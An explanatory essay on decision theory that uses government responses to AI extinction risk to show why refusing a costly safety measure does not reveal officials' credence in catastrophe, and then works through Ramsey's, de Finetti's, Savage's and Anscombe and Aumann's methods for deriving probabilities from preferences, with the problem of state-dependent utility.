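# Separating probability from stakes when inferring beliefs from policy choices

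## Four explanations for a government's refusal to act

Any choice under uncertainty depends on how likely the chooser thinks each outcome is and how much the chooser cares about it. Decision theory, the formal study of such choices, separates these two judgements, but people arguing about politics often conflate them. When a government declines an expensive measure against some danger, observers tend to conclude that its officials think the danger is remote. They may be right, but officials who don't think the danger is remote may also refuse because they care less about the loss than their critics do, think the measure costs too much, or doubt that it would work.

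The dispute over artificial intelligence is a current example. Some researchers warn that AI systems are becoming too hard to control and could kill everyone. On 10 September 2026, reporters asked President Donald Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he answered (Mason, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, 2026). He did express concern that the United States would be "in a very bad position" if it failed to win the AI race with China. Within days he also dismissed the push for guardrails on AI (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

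Observers have inferred what officials believe from conduct of this kind. The commentator Bill O'Reilly told an interviewer that Trump was "not scared" of AI and saw Chinese dominance as the greater threat, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which warns against building superhuman AI, a policy adviser says that as of June 2025 Congress generally did not seem to believe the companies when they said they were working on superintelligence. How far a refusal can support such claims depends on what went into the decision to refuse.

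### The condition for acting

In decision theory, a *state* is one of the ways the world might turn out, which the chooser does not control. An *act* is an option, and each act gives some outcome in each state. A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. A *utility* is a number for how much the chooser values an outcome. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum, over all states, of the chooser's credence in the state times the utility of the act's outcome in that state. The standard theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility.

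The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. She thinks rain is 60% likely. Staying dry but burdened is worth 5 to her, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, she still ranks the outcomes in the same order and still thinks rain is 60% likely, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so she leaves it. A neighbour who saw her leave without it and concluded that she expected a dry day would be wrong.

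A government faced with an AI safety measure has the same kind of problem. Let p be its credence that an AI catastrophe occurs if it declines the measure. Let e be the measure's *efficacy*, the fraction by which the government expects the measure to cut that probability, so that adoption leaves a probability of p × (1 − e). Let L be the value that the government places on the harm and C the cost of the measure, both in dollars. C covers everything the government gives up by acting, including lost growth and lost ground to a rival. With an undisturbed future set at zero, the two acts compare as follows:

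- Expected utility of declining: −p × L
- Expected utility of adopting: −p × (1 − e) × L − C

Adopting comes out ahead when the difference between them is positive, which gives the condition for acting:

**p × e × L > C**

The product p × e has a plain meaning. The world might be one in which catastrophe comes whatever the government does, one in which it comes unless the measure is in place, or one in which it never comes. The measure buys something only in the middle case, and p × e is the government's credence that it is in that case. It pays C in all three. (The derivation treats a dollar as worth the same in each of them. That is a substantial assumption, and where it fails, beliefs become harder still to read from choices.)

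### The four readings with numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that a government thinks catastrophe has a 5% chance, expects a measure to cut that chance by a fifth, values the harm at $200 trillion and would have to pay $1 trillion for the measure. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.20 × $200 trillion = $2 trillion, twice the cost, so the government should act. A large enough change in any one of the four numbers would reverse the decision.

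| Government | p | e | L | C | p × e × L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% | 20% | $200tn | $1tn | $2tn | Acts |
| Low credence | **2%** | 20% | $200tn | $1tn | $0.8tn | Refuses |
| Low valuation of the harm | 5% | 20% | **$80tn** | $1tn | $0.8tn | Refuses |
| High cost | 5% | 20% | $200tn | **$2.5tn** | $2tn | Refuses |
| Weak measure | 5% | **8%** | $200tn | $1tn | $0.8tn | Refuses |

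Three of the four governments that refuse have the same credence as the one that acts. A government that refuses can even have a higher credence. If its credence is 10% but the measure removes only 4% of the risk, the expected benefit is again $0.8 trillion.

Published estimates show the same sensitivity. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the test to a package of US spending against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they derive a probability of about 1.85% over a decade from published risk estimates. They project that the package would cost less than $400 billion and cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, an efficacy of about 5%. They value the harm using the value of a statistical life, the sum that US agencies attach to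 preventing one expected death. At the Department of Transportation's lowest figure, $7 million, and after heavy discounting because the benefit arrives late, the reduction is worth at least $646 billion, so the package passes the test.

Small changes to these cautious inputs would reverse the result. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the same reduction in risk would be too expensive for the United States alone if it cost $1 trillion. If the package cut the risk by 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.1, the benefit would fall to about $323 billion, below the cost. The result also depends on the value placed on a year of healthy life. At $100,000 per year, they estimate a benefit of about $412 billion, which barely exceeds the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American health researchers often cite, the benefit would be about half that, well below the cost.

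Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose low inputs, and on the figures they think more reasonable, the benefit is over 20 times the cost. A government that refused would then have to disagree with them by a factor of more than 20. Three ordinary disagreements about quantities that nobody has measured well could produce that gap, since a credence three times lower, an efficacy three times lower and a valuation two and a half times lower multiply to 22.5. So a refusal need not have one cause, and there may be no single mistaken belief for an observer to find.

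Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks the broader question of what share of its income a country should devote to the problem at all. In his model, the best spending is zero when the effectiveness of spending, multiplied by the value of the lives it could protect, falls below one. At his central values, which include a 1% risk of extinction, that product is about 3, and the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year. The product drops to 0.6 if spending is five times less effective, or if the share of the risk that any amount of spending could remove is five times smaller. It drops to 0.3 if the risk is 0.1%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in 33.1% of the runs. He traces those runs to a risk that is either very small or very hard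 to reduce, and someone who saw only the zero budget could not tell which.

His results count against the explanation that the government places a low value on life, at least within the model. Halving the value of a life from $10 million to $5 million still leaves optimal spending at 8.3% of GDP. By his approximation, the value would have to fall to about a third of the usual official figure before a low valuation alone justified spending nothing. But a cabinet doesn't have to use the regulators' figure, and a government that gives a speculative death less weight than a traffic death could easily fall below that threshold.

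### What one refusal establishes

Suppose the government does weigh expected costs against expected benefits. Then its refusal at cost C establishes that p × e × L is no greater than C. This is an upper limit on a product. It becomes an upper limit on credence only when the observer divides by the other two terms:

**p ≤ C ÷ (e × L)**

An observer who assumes the example's starting values, with e at 20%, L at $200 trillion and C at $1 trillion, will conclude that the government's credence is at most 2.5%. The correct limit is 6.25% if the government values the harm at $80 trillion, if the real cost is $2.5 trillion, or if the government expects the measure to remove only 8% of the risk. A refusal may also set no limit at all. If the government values the harm at $40 trillion and expects the measure to remove 2% of the risk, e × L is $0.8 trillion, which is less than the cost, so even a government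 certain of catastrophe would refuse.

How much an observer learns from a refusal also depends on the measure's cost. A government that turns down a trillion-dollar programme may still be quite worried. Turning down something very cheap, such as a requirement that developers report accidents, sets a much lower ceiling on p × e × L. But a cheap measure may also do little, so the low ceiling could reflect only its low efficacy.

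Economists already make this kind of inference in the opposite direction, using a known probability to infer a value. As Shulman and Thornley explain, US agencies estimate the value of a statistical life mainly from the extra pay people receive for dangerous jobs, where the risk of death is roughly known. Observers of AI policy know neither the government's beliefs about the risk nor the value it places on reducing it, so they assume a value, usually their own, and infer the belief from the choice. A pattern of choices, particularly among bets, can be better evidence of beliefs than one refusal, but Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, examines when even that approach goes wrong.

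All of this assumes that the government weighed probability and stakes. If it acted out of habit or inattention, or used a different decision rule, we can't infer its beliefs from its refusal. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, describes how analysts infer a state's purpose from its acts, and proposes as one alternative that such acts are often the outputs of large organisations following standard procedures. If an agency declines a measure because it has no procedure for considering it, the refusal is not evidence of any credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that expected utility theory also makes faulty predictions about many real choices by individuals.

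### Which argument answers which reading

The distinction matters to anyone deciding how to persuade a government to change course. Critics who take the refusal as a sign of disbelief will bring more evidence of danger, such as expert surveys, accident reports, and demonstrations of systems that misbehave. In the example, evidence that raised the low-credence government's estimate from 2% to 5% would change its decision, but it wouldn't change the decisions of the other three, which already put the probability at 5%.

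Those three would also act if their credence rose above 6.25%. But critics who themselves put the probability at 5% cannot honestly argue for a figure that high. They would do better to address the term on which they and the government differ.

If a government places a low value on avoiding the catastrophe, the useful argument is about what the catastrophe would destroy and whose losses count, questions that no laboratory result will settle. Shulman and Thornley's main calculation covers only American lives, and they note that the package would also protect people in other countries. Jones finds that giving weight to one future generation, the same size as the present one, raises the best level of spending in his central case from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

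If cost is the obstacle, a cheaper measure or an agreement to split the cost would help more than another warning. Shulman and Thornley suggest that the $1 trillion intervention could be worth funding for a coalition of countries that shared the cost. Acting may also cause a government to fall behind a competitor, and how far depends on what the competitor does. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the level of risk at which pausing becomes a state's best response varies with the capability gap between the rivals.

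A government that doubts a measure will work needs proof that it does. Observers can easily overlook such doubts, as a comparison from Jones shows. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The country now spends very little on AI risk, but that doesn't necessarily mean it thinks the risk is far smaller than 0.3%. Staying at home was a known way to avoid infection, and much of the sacrifice came from individuals protecting themselves. For AI, Jones points out that one also has to account for how effective the spending would be, and a government may sincerely not know what its spending would achieve.

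Officials can think catastrophe unlikely for more than one reason. *If Anyone Builds It* also reports that nearly everyone in power seems to imagine that somebody else will solve the problem. An official who thinks this way may accept every technical warning and still give catastrophe a low probability, because he expects the companies or another agency to prevent it. More evidence that the technology is dangerous will not change his estimate much, but evidence that nobody is dealing with the danger might.

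Trump's answer in September 2026 supports two readings, because he said both that he has no concerns about extinction and that he worries about falling behind China. Mason reports that in the same week Evan Hubinger, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. That estimate addresses the first statement, but the second is about what the United States would lose by slowing down. To answer it, a critic would have to show that the country could slow down without giving up its lead, or that the lead is worth less than Trump thinks.

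## How Savage's theorem derives a probability from preferences

Observers who infer a government's beliefs from its conduct are relying, usually without knowing it, on an idea that the philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out in 1926. Ramsey considered a person choosing between options whose results depend on facts the person does not know. If the person's degrees of belief and the value they place on the results together determine the choice, an observer who saw enough choices should be able to infer both. Later theorists built on the idea with *representation theorems*, which prove that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. The most famous is by the statistician Leonard Savage. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, cite a judgement that Ramsey's own theory was virtually unknown until Savage's book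 appeared in 1954.

### Ramsey's coin and de Finetti's ticket

Whether someone bets on an event depends on both how likely she thinks the event is and how much she wants the prize, so an observer seems to need to know one to measure the other. Ramsey avoided this problem by using an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth the agent does not care about. Suppose a woman does not care how a coin lands. If she is indifferent between a bet that pays $100 on heads and one that pays $100 on tails, she must think heads as likely as tails, because the bets do not differ in any other way she cares about. The observer has then found an event to which she assigns a probability of one half, while assuming almost nothing about what she values.

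Her values come next and her other beliefs last, as *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem* summarises the method. Set the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of $100 at 1. Suppose she would swap the $100 bet on heads for $40 in hand, but not for less. Then $40 has a utility of 0.5. Further coin bets, between nothing and $40 or between $40 and $100, locate the halfway points of those stretches, and repeated halving fills in the scale as finely as the observer likes. Now suppose she would swap a $100 bet on snow tomorrow for $15, and $15 sits at 0.2 on her scale. Her credence in snow is 0.2. In general, if she is indifferent between a sure outcome c and a bet that gives x if the event occurs and y if it does not:

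**credence = (u(c) − u(y)) ÷ (u(x) − u(y))**

The coin has to be neutral for this to work. If heads also meant losing her job, her choice between heads and tails would depend partly on how much $100 matters to someone out of work.

In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used a more direct method, which infers a person's credence from the price she puts on a bet. By this method, a person who values a ticket that pays $100 on some event at $30 has a betting rate, and so a credence, of 30%. The method understates the credences of the woman with the coin, because each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before. She values the ticket on heads at $40, so her betting rate is 40%, but she thinks heads is 50% likely. Her betting rate for snow is 15%, but her credence is 20%. De Finetti's rates equal credences only when utility is linear in the prize, or, as Baccelli puts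 it, when the bettor is neutral towards risk.

De Finetti started from money and derived probability. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started from known probabilities and derived utility. *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that Savage derived both probability and utility from preferences alone.

### Savage's ordering of acts

*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, revised from the 1954 edition) begins with states, acts and outcomes. An outcome is anything that may happen to the person. In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. If he breaks it into the bowl, he gets a six-egg omelet in the state where the egg is good and no omelet in the state where it is rotten. If he breaks it into a saucer first, he gets a six-egg omelet or a five-egg omelet, and has a saucer to wash either way. If he throws it away unopened,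 he gets a five-egg omelet.

The theorem starts from a ranking of all such acts. Savage wanted to infer this ranking from behaviour, because he thought a belief that showed up only in answers to questions had no place in a theory of decision. To learn whether a man thinks his brown egg is more likely to be good than his white one, Savage would offer him a dollar for a correct guess and watch which egg he picks. He would also promise that, whatever happens, the man may exchange both eggs for two good ones. This promise serves the same purpose as Ramsey's neutral coin, because it removes any private reason the man has to hope that one egg is good. Nobody can make a government a similar offer that removes its stake in what happens to its country.

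An observer learns only a little of a person's ranking from one choice. Savage describes a hot man who would like a swim best, then a shower, then a beer. Once he has chosen the swim, an observer can no longer learn how he ranks the other two, because offering them now means offering a swim with a shower or a swim with a beer. The statistician W. Allen Wallis suggested to Savage that the man rank all three, the experimenter draw two at random, and the man receive whichever of them he ranked higher. Similarly, a government that rejects an AI measure shows only that it preferred some alternative, and the rest of its ranking stays hidden.

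Savage did not claim that real people have complete preference rankings. He called it "utterly ridiculous" to expect anyone to choose a single plan for a whole life, and thought even a picnic too complicated to plan this way. He meant his theory for what he called small worlds, which are deliberately simplified problems. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that Savage's successors apply it everywhere. Savage also used the postulates chiefly to check his own decisions for consistency and regarded them as only a crude description of how people behave, whereas anyone who infers beliefs from someone else's choices needs that description to be accurate.

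### What the postulates require

The central step in Savage's theorem is to define "more probable" by preferences between bets. Suppose a person can choose between a bet on event A and a bet on event B. Each gives her the same better prize if its event occurs and the same worse prize otherwise. If she prefers the bet on A, then A is, by definition, more probable to her than B. Five of Savage's postulates ensure that this relation has the properties a comparison of probabilities should have.

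Under the first postulate, she can rank any two acts, and her rankings never run in a circle. Under the second, which grew out of what Savage called the sure-thing principle, if two acts share an outcome in some states, her choice between them must not depend on what that outcome is. Savage illustrates the principle with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win. The businessman should therefore buy it without waiting for the result. For likelihoods, the second postulate means that if she thinks snow more probable than hail, she also thinks "snow or sunshine" more probable than "hail or sunshine".

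Under the third postulate, prizes rank the same in every state. If she prefers $100 to $50, she must still prefer it after learning that it has snowed, or anything else she thought possible. (The postulate exempts *null events*, which make no difference to her preferences.) Under the fourth, the size of the prize does not change which event she bets on, so a man who would bet on the brown egg for a dollar would also bet on it for a penny. Savage admits that the man might not bother to think for a penny, and sets the difficulty aside by pretending that thinking takes no effort. The fifth postulate requires only that she not be indifferent between all outcomes.

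Baccelli uses the case of Mr. Smith to show what the third and fourth postulates exclude. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and an observer wants to learn from his bets what he thinks of her chances. Suppose he thinks they are even, and her death would make him cautious, so that a prize is worth its dollar amount to him if she lives but only the square root of that amount if she dies. The observer lets him choose between a bet that pays $100 if she dies and one that pays $100 if some other event occurs, which he thinks is 10% likely and which can occur only if she lives. The bet on her death has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the other bet has 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he bets on the 10% event. With a $9 prize the figures are 1.5 and 0.9, so he bets on her death instead. This switch violates the fourth postulate, and the observer cannot tell from his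 bets which event he thinks is more likely.

Suppose Mr. Smith thinks his wife has a one-in-three chance of dying, and that grief would turn him against worldly goods, so that he would prefer less money to more. He would still rather bet on something impossible than on her death, since winning would only burden him. His ranking of prizes reverses in one state, which the third postulate forbids. Neither husband's beliefs are confused. Baccelli makes a similar point about the fourth postulate, which he describes as a condition for the measurement to succeed and not a test of whether someone is rational.

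### A three-state example

The woman who was betting on snow can now bet on whether tomorrow will be dry, rainy or snowy, and she has no plans that depend on the weather. Each bet pays $100 if she is right and nothing if she is wrong. She prefers betting on dry to betting on rain, and betting on rain to betting on snow, but she would rather bet on "rain or snow" than on dry.

Together with the postulates, these preferences rank all eight events that the three states can form, from the impossible to the certain, but they do not yet determine numerical probabilities. Credences of 45% for dry, 35% for rain and 20% for snow fit the preferences, but so do 40%, 31% and 29%, or 49%, 48% and 3%. Gaifman and Liu note that when the number of events is finite, preferences generally limit the probabilities without determining a unique set.

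Savage's sixth postulate closes the gap. It requires that whenever she thinks A less probable than B, she can divide the states into pieces so small that adding any one of them to A still leaves it less probable than B. Savage used repeated coin tosses to make this plausible. Suppose the woman thinks all 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails in ten tosses are equally likely. Each kind of weather then divides into 1,024 finer states, and she can compare a bet on snow with a bet on any number of the sequences. If she prefers the bet on snow to a bet on 204 sequences, but prefers a bet on 205 to the bet on snow, her credence in snow lies between 204/1,024 and 205/1,024. More tosses narrow the range.

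| State | Range after 4 tosses (16 sequences) | Range after 10 tosses (1,024 sequences) |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 7 to 8 sequences: 43.8% to 50.0% | 460 to 461 sequences: 44.9% to 45.0% |
| Rain | 5 to 6 sequences: 31.3% to 37.5% | 358 to 359 sequences: 35.0% to 35.1% |
| Snow | 3 to 4 sequences: 18.8% to 25.0% | 204 to 205 sequences: 19.9% to 20.0% |

*Subjective Expected Utility* (Denti, 2015) sketches the general proof, which follows the same lines. The proof divides the states into 2ⁿ equally probable pieces, counts how many it takes to match an event, and lets n grow. The upper and lower limits then converge on one number. Most of the proof consists of showing that these numbers add up as probabilities should. Savage did not have to assume that the person owns a fair coin, because the sixth postulate, with the others, guarantees the equal pieces. Together they also guarantee infinitely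 many states, so the theorem does not apply to a problem with only three.

With probabilities in hand, the utilities follow. Consider an act that pays $100 if tomorrow is dry, $40 if it rains and nothing if it snows. For this woman it amounts to a lottery with a 45% chance of $100 and a 35% chance of $40. Savage proved that a person who obeys his postulates is indifferent between acts that amount to the same lottery, which lets him find utilities by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method. With $40 at 0.5 as before, the act's expected utility is 0.45 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.625, so she prefers it to $100 on "rain or snow", which is worth 0.55. The same sum predicts her choice between any two acts. If P(s) is her credence in state s and f(s) is the outcome of act f in that state, she prefers f to g exactly when

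**the sum over s of P(s) × u(f(s)) exceeds the sum over s of P(s) × u(g(s)).**

A seventh postulate, mainly technical, covers acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

### Anscombe and Aumann's roulette wheel

In 1963 the statistician Frank Anscombe and the game theorist Robert Aumann reached the same result in a much simpler way, by letting people bet on devices whose odds everyone knows. HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* distinguishes horse races, where people must judge the chances for themselves, from roulette wheels, where the odds are known. An act in this framework assigns a spin of a particular wheel to each horse that might win.

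Most of their axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's, carried over to these two-stage bets. The main one, independence, is that if a person prefers f to g, she must also prefer a gamble between f and a third act h to a gamble between g and h at the same odds. Anscombe and Aumann also assume that she does not mind whether the wheel spins before or after the race, and that her ranking of wheels does not depend on which horse wins.

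Measuring a credence then requires finding just one matching lottery, an idea highlighted in *A Definition of Subjective Probability by Anscombe and Aumann*, a set of reading notes on the 1963 paper. The woman chooses between $100 if it snows and $100 if a wheel with a known chance q comes up. Her credence in snow is the value of q at which she doesn't care which bet she holds, here 20%. This procedure doesn't need infinitely many states. In exchange, the framework requires wheels to rank the same in every state, which takes the place of Savage's third and fourth postulates together. This requirement rules out both the cautious Mr. Smith and the ascetic one, and Baccelli notes that the framework cannot fully express the difference between them.

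### What exactly is unique

Textbooks usually say, as Baccelli (2021) does in *Expected Utility in 3D*, that the probability is absolutely unique and the utility is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Doubling all the woman's utilities and adding three would change none of her choices. But raising her credence in snow from 20% to 25%, with the utilities of the prizes unchanged, would change some of them, such as her choice between a bet on snow and a bet on 230 of the 1,024 sequences.

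Savage's probability is unique only among representations with *state-independent utility*, meaning that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, quotes the economist Edi Karni, who calls state-independent utility a convention that the axioms do not imply. The third and fourth postulates require only that a person rank prizes the same way and have the same attitude to risk in every state. Someone who values every prize half as much when it snows would satisfy both postulates, and her bets would fit many different credences in snow.

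### Prosperity, whether or not catastrophe occurs

An act that pays $40 whatever the weather is a *constant act*, one that gives the same outcome in every state. Savage uses constant acts to define preference between outcomes, so preferring $100 to $40 means preferring the act that yields $100 in every state to one that yields $40 in every state. His derivation of utilities needs a constant act for every outcome, although he never lists this among his postulates. Gaifman and Liu object that many such acts are impossible. The cook would have to consider a good six-egg omelet made from five good eggs and a rotten one. A traveller would have to consider arriving by plane on a day when the airline cancelled the flight. People can imagine such impossible acts, but Savage's method also requires them to rank these acts alongside the real options.

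In AI policy, the corresponding act is "prosperity, whether or not catastrophe occurs". If catastrophe means extinction, this act is contradictory, and no government's choices could show how the government ranks it.

Gaifman and Liu prove that two constant acts are enough, provided that the person prefers one to the other and that each act under consideration has finitely many outcomes. Two such acts are available in the omelet example, because the cook can win a dollar or nothing whether or not the egg is rotten. The result would also help with an AI disaster that left banks and courts working and most people alive. It does not help with extinction, because nobody would be left to win the dollar or go without it.

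Describing the outcomes more fully can satisfy the third postulate, but it makes some constant acts impossible. Savage discusses a man who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket for a picnic and does not yet know whether there will be water. If the outcomes are simply owning the suit and owning the racket, his preference between them depends on whether there is water, which violates the third postulate. Savage replies that the true outcomes are fuller, such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a hot beach with a useless racket. But nobody can have a refreshing swim where there is no water, so no act can produce that outcome in every state, as a constant act must. "A lead over China in AI" raises the same difficulty. Under that brief description, the lead could exist with or without a catastrophe, but a government would hardly value it equally in both cases. If the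 description includes everything that makes the lead worth having, no such lead can exist in a catastrophe.

### States that the choice cannot alter

Savage's states are also beyond the chooser's control. As Baccelli puts it, someone who bets tries to benefit from how the world goes and not to change it. A government adopts a safety measure in order to change how the world goes, by making catastrophe less likely. (Some theorists have treated this kind of influence as a way of identifying beliefs.)

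The framework can handle this difficulty if its states describe how the world would respond to each act. Savage gives the example of a cook who does not know whether one rotten egg will spoil a six-egg omelet. He replaces the two states of the egg, good and rotten, with four that also specify whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. The condition for acting also uses states defined this way, and the relevant credence is the government's credence that catastrophe will occur unless it adopts the measure.

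But no bookmaker could settle a bet on that state. If the government adopts the measure and no catastrophe follows, nobody can tell whether the measure prevented one or none was coming. If it declines and catastrophe follows, nobody can tell whether the measure would have worked. Savage's method would define the government's credence by its preferences among such bets.

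## Why the same preferences fit many different probabilities

One of the invented governments that refused a measure put the probability of catastrophe at 2% and valued the harm at $200 trillion. Another put the probability at 5% and valued the harm at $80 trillion. In both cases p × L is $4 trillion, so the two governments would make the same decision about every measure, whatever its cost and efficacy. An observer could not tell them apart from those decisions.

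A complete ranking of acts, including bets, determines a unique probability for each event only if utility is state-independent. Savage's theorem derives a single probability for each event from such a ranking, but his postulates do not guarantee state-independence. Without that assumption, the ranking determines only the product of credence and value for each outcome in each state, and there are infinitely many ways to divide those products into a credence and a value.

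### The algebra

Take a person who maximises expected utility, with credence p(s) in each state s and utility u(x) for each outcome x. Pick any positive number a(s) for each state. Multiply her credence in the state by a(s), and divide the utility of every outcome in that state by the same number. The new credences will not usually add up to one, so divide them all by their total, T:

- New credence in s: q(s) = p(s) × a(s) ÷ T
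- New utility of x in s: v(x, s) = u(x) ÷ a(s)

When the new credence multiplies the new utility, a(s) cancels:

**q(s) × v(x, s) = p(s) × u(x) ÷ T**

T is the same for every state and every act, so the new expected utility of each act is the old one divided by a positive constant. This doesn't change which of two acts has the higher expected utility, so the person's preferences stay the same in every choice they could face.

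Suppose two officials are considering a reserve fund that pays out $100 million if a catastrophe happens and costs $10 million if it doesn't. The catastrophe would leave people alive to spend the money. Official A thinks it is 10% likely and values an extra dollar equally whether or not it happens. Official B thinks it is 1% likely but would value an extra dollar 11 times as much if it happened. The fund's value is 0.10 × 100 − 0.90 × 10 = 1 for A and 0.01 × 11 × 100 − 0.99 × 10 = 1.1 for B, so both accept. If the cost rises to $12 million, the values are −0.8 and −0.88, and both refuse. B's value is always 1.1 times A's, so the two officials agree about every fund of this kind, and both refuse this one once its cost passes about $11.1 million.

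All that their choices determine is the odds of catastrophe multiplied by m, the value of an extra dollar in a catastrophe relative to its value otherwise:

**[p ÷ (1 − p)] × m = 1/9**

Any credence above zero and below 100% satisfies this equation for some m.

| Credence in catastrophe | Relative value of an extra dollar there (m) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 111 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 10% | 1 |
| 50% | 0.11 |
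| 90% | 0.012 |

Someone who assumes that a dollar is worth the same in both states will infer that all five officials assign a probability of 10%. That is 100 times the first official's actual probability and one-ninth of the last official's.

Watching how the officials respond to news does not reveal their probabilities either. Suppose both learn of an accident that was four times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. A's credence rises from 10% to 31%, and B's from 1% to about 4%. The most each would pay for the fund rises from $11.1 million to $44.4 million. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, make the general point that two such descriptions of a person, updated on the same evidence, give different probabilities but the same preferences. If a government doubled its safety budget after an accident, we could tell that the accident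 had influenced it, but not what probability it had started with.

The woman who was betting on the weather has the same problem. Her bets gave credences of 45% for dry, 35% for rain and 20% for snow, but other descriptions fit them equally well:

| | Dry | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credences if money is always worth the same | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Credences if money is worth half as much in snow | 37.5% | 29.2% | 33.3% |
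| Credences if money is worth 78% as much in rain and 44% as much in snow | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Ramsey's neutral coin lets an observer compare how much a person values different prizes without involving the weather, but that isn't enough to infer how likely she thinks snow is. A bet on snow pays out only when it snows. If she values money half as much then, she will pay little for the bet even if she thinks snow is fairly likely.

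The last row illustrates a more general result. *Expected Utility in 3D* notes that an observer could ascribe the same credences, such as equal credences in all states, to everyone who obeys Savage's postulates, and attribute every difference in their behaviour to what they value. On that interpretation, a government that spends heavily on AI safety and one that spends nothing might agree completely about how likely the danger is.

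Baccelli also points out that a full set of choices largely identifies what a person wants within each state but leaves her beliefs almost completely open. Rescaling the states does not change how she ranks outcomes within any state that matters to her, or how cautious she is with money there. Most decision theorists want no more than that from a measurement of utility.

Even more probabilities can fit the same preferences when people's actions might affect what happens. Suppose the woman thinks that betting on snow raises its chance from 20% to 25%, but she would enjoy winnings from that bet only 80% as much. Since 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, she values the bet the same as before. Baccelli shows that a person whose beliefs and values both vary with her act can still satisfy all of Savage's postulates if the two variations cancel out.

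### Dollars and yen

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990), in *State-Dependent Utilities*, gave an example based on exchange rates rather than feelings. A dollar buys 100 yen in the first of three possible states, 125 in the second and 150 in the third. An agent is indifferent between three tickets, each paying $1 in a different state and nothing in the others. If a dollar is worth the same to him in every state, he must assign each state a probability of 1/3.

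Now suppose that an observer offers the same agent tickets in yen. The agent values a dollar and its equivalent in yen equally in any state, so he is indifferent between a ticket paying ¥100 in the first state, one paying ¥125 in the second and one paying ¥150 in the third. The observer assumes that a yen is worth the same to the agent in every state, and so concludes that the agent thinks the first state is the most likely, because he accepts the smallest prize there. The inferred probabilities are proportional to 1/100, 1/125 and 1/150, and dividing each by their sum gives the last column.

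| State | Yen per dollar | Probability with dollars held constant | Probability with yen held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | .3333 | .4054 |
| Second | 125 | .3333 | .3243 |
| Third | 150 | .3333 | .2703 |

The agent has the same preferences throughout and violates no axiom in either currency. The inferred probabilities differ because the observer chose different constant acts. "One dollar in every state" and "one yen in every state" both look constant, but if the exchange rate varies between states, at most one of them can be worth the same to the agent in every state. His bets do not show which one is, if either.

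Analysts can infer different probabilities from the same decisions if they measure a policy's gains differently. If the amount of money a government would give up for some military advantage depends on whether a catastrophe occurs, an analyst who counts the government's gains in dollars will infer a different probability of catastrophe than one who counts them in military advantage.

### Four versions of Mr. Smith

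The case of Mr. Smith, whose wife faces an operation that will cure or kill her, comes from letters between the game theorist Robert Aumann and Savage. The economist Jacques Drèze included the first, Aumann (1987), *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, in a volume of his essays. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli develops the case into four versions, two of which have already illustrated Savage's third and fourth postulates. Baccelli supposes that Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure. Mrs. Smith wants his professional opinion of her chances, perhaps to decide whether to have the operation, and she asks a decision theorist to infer that opinion from his bets.

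In all four versions, a prize of x dollars is worth x to Smith if his wife lives. The versions differ in what the prize is worth to him if she dies.

| Mr. Smith | His credence in her death | Value of $x if she dies | What the theorist infers from his bets | Postulate he violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1/2 | √x | No consistent ranking of events | Fourth |
| Ascetic | 1/3 | −x | Her death is less likely than an impossible event | Third |
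| Devastated | 1/2 | The same for every x | Her death has probability 0 | None |
| Downhearted | 1/2 | x ÷ 2 | Her death has probability 1/3 | None |

The cautious Smith's bets depend on the size of the prize, which the fourth postulate forbids. Karni and Schmeidler find the same pattern in a life insurance example, where a man is neutral towards risk with money he will have while alive but cautious about money paid after his death. For a $100 prize, he would rather bet on an event with a 5% chance that can occur only if he lives than on one with a 33% chance that can occur only if he dies. For a $25 prize, he prefers the other bet. Savage's method works for any attitude to risk, as long as it is the same in every state.

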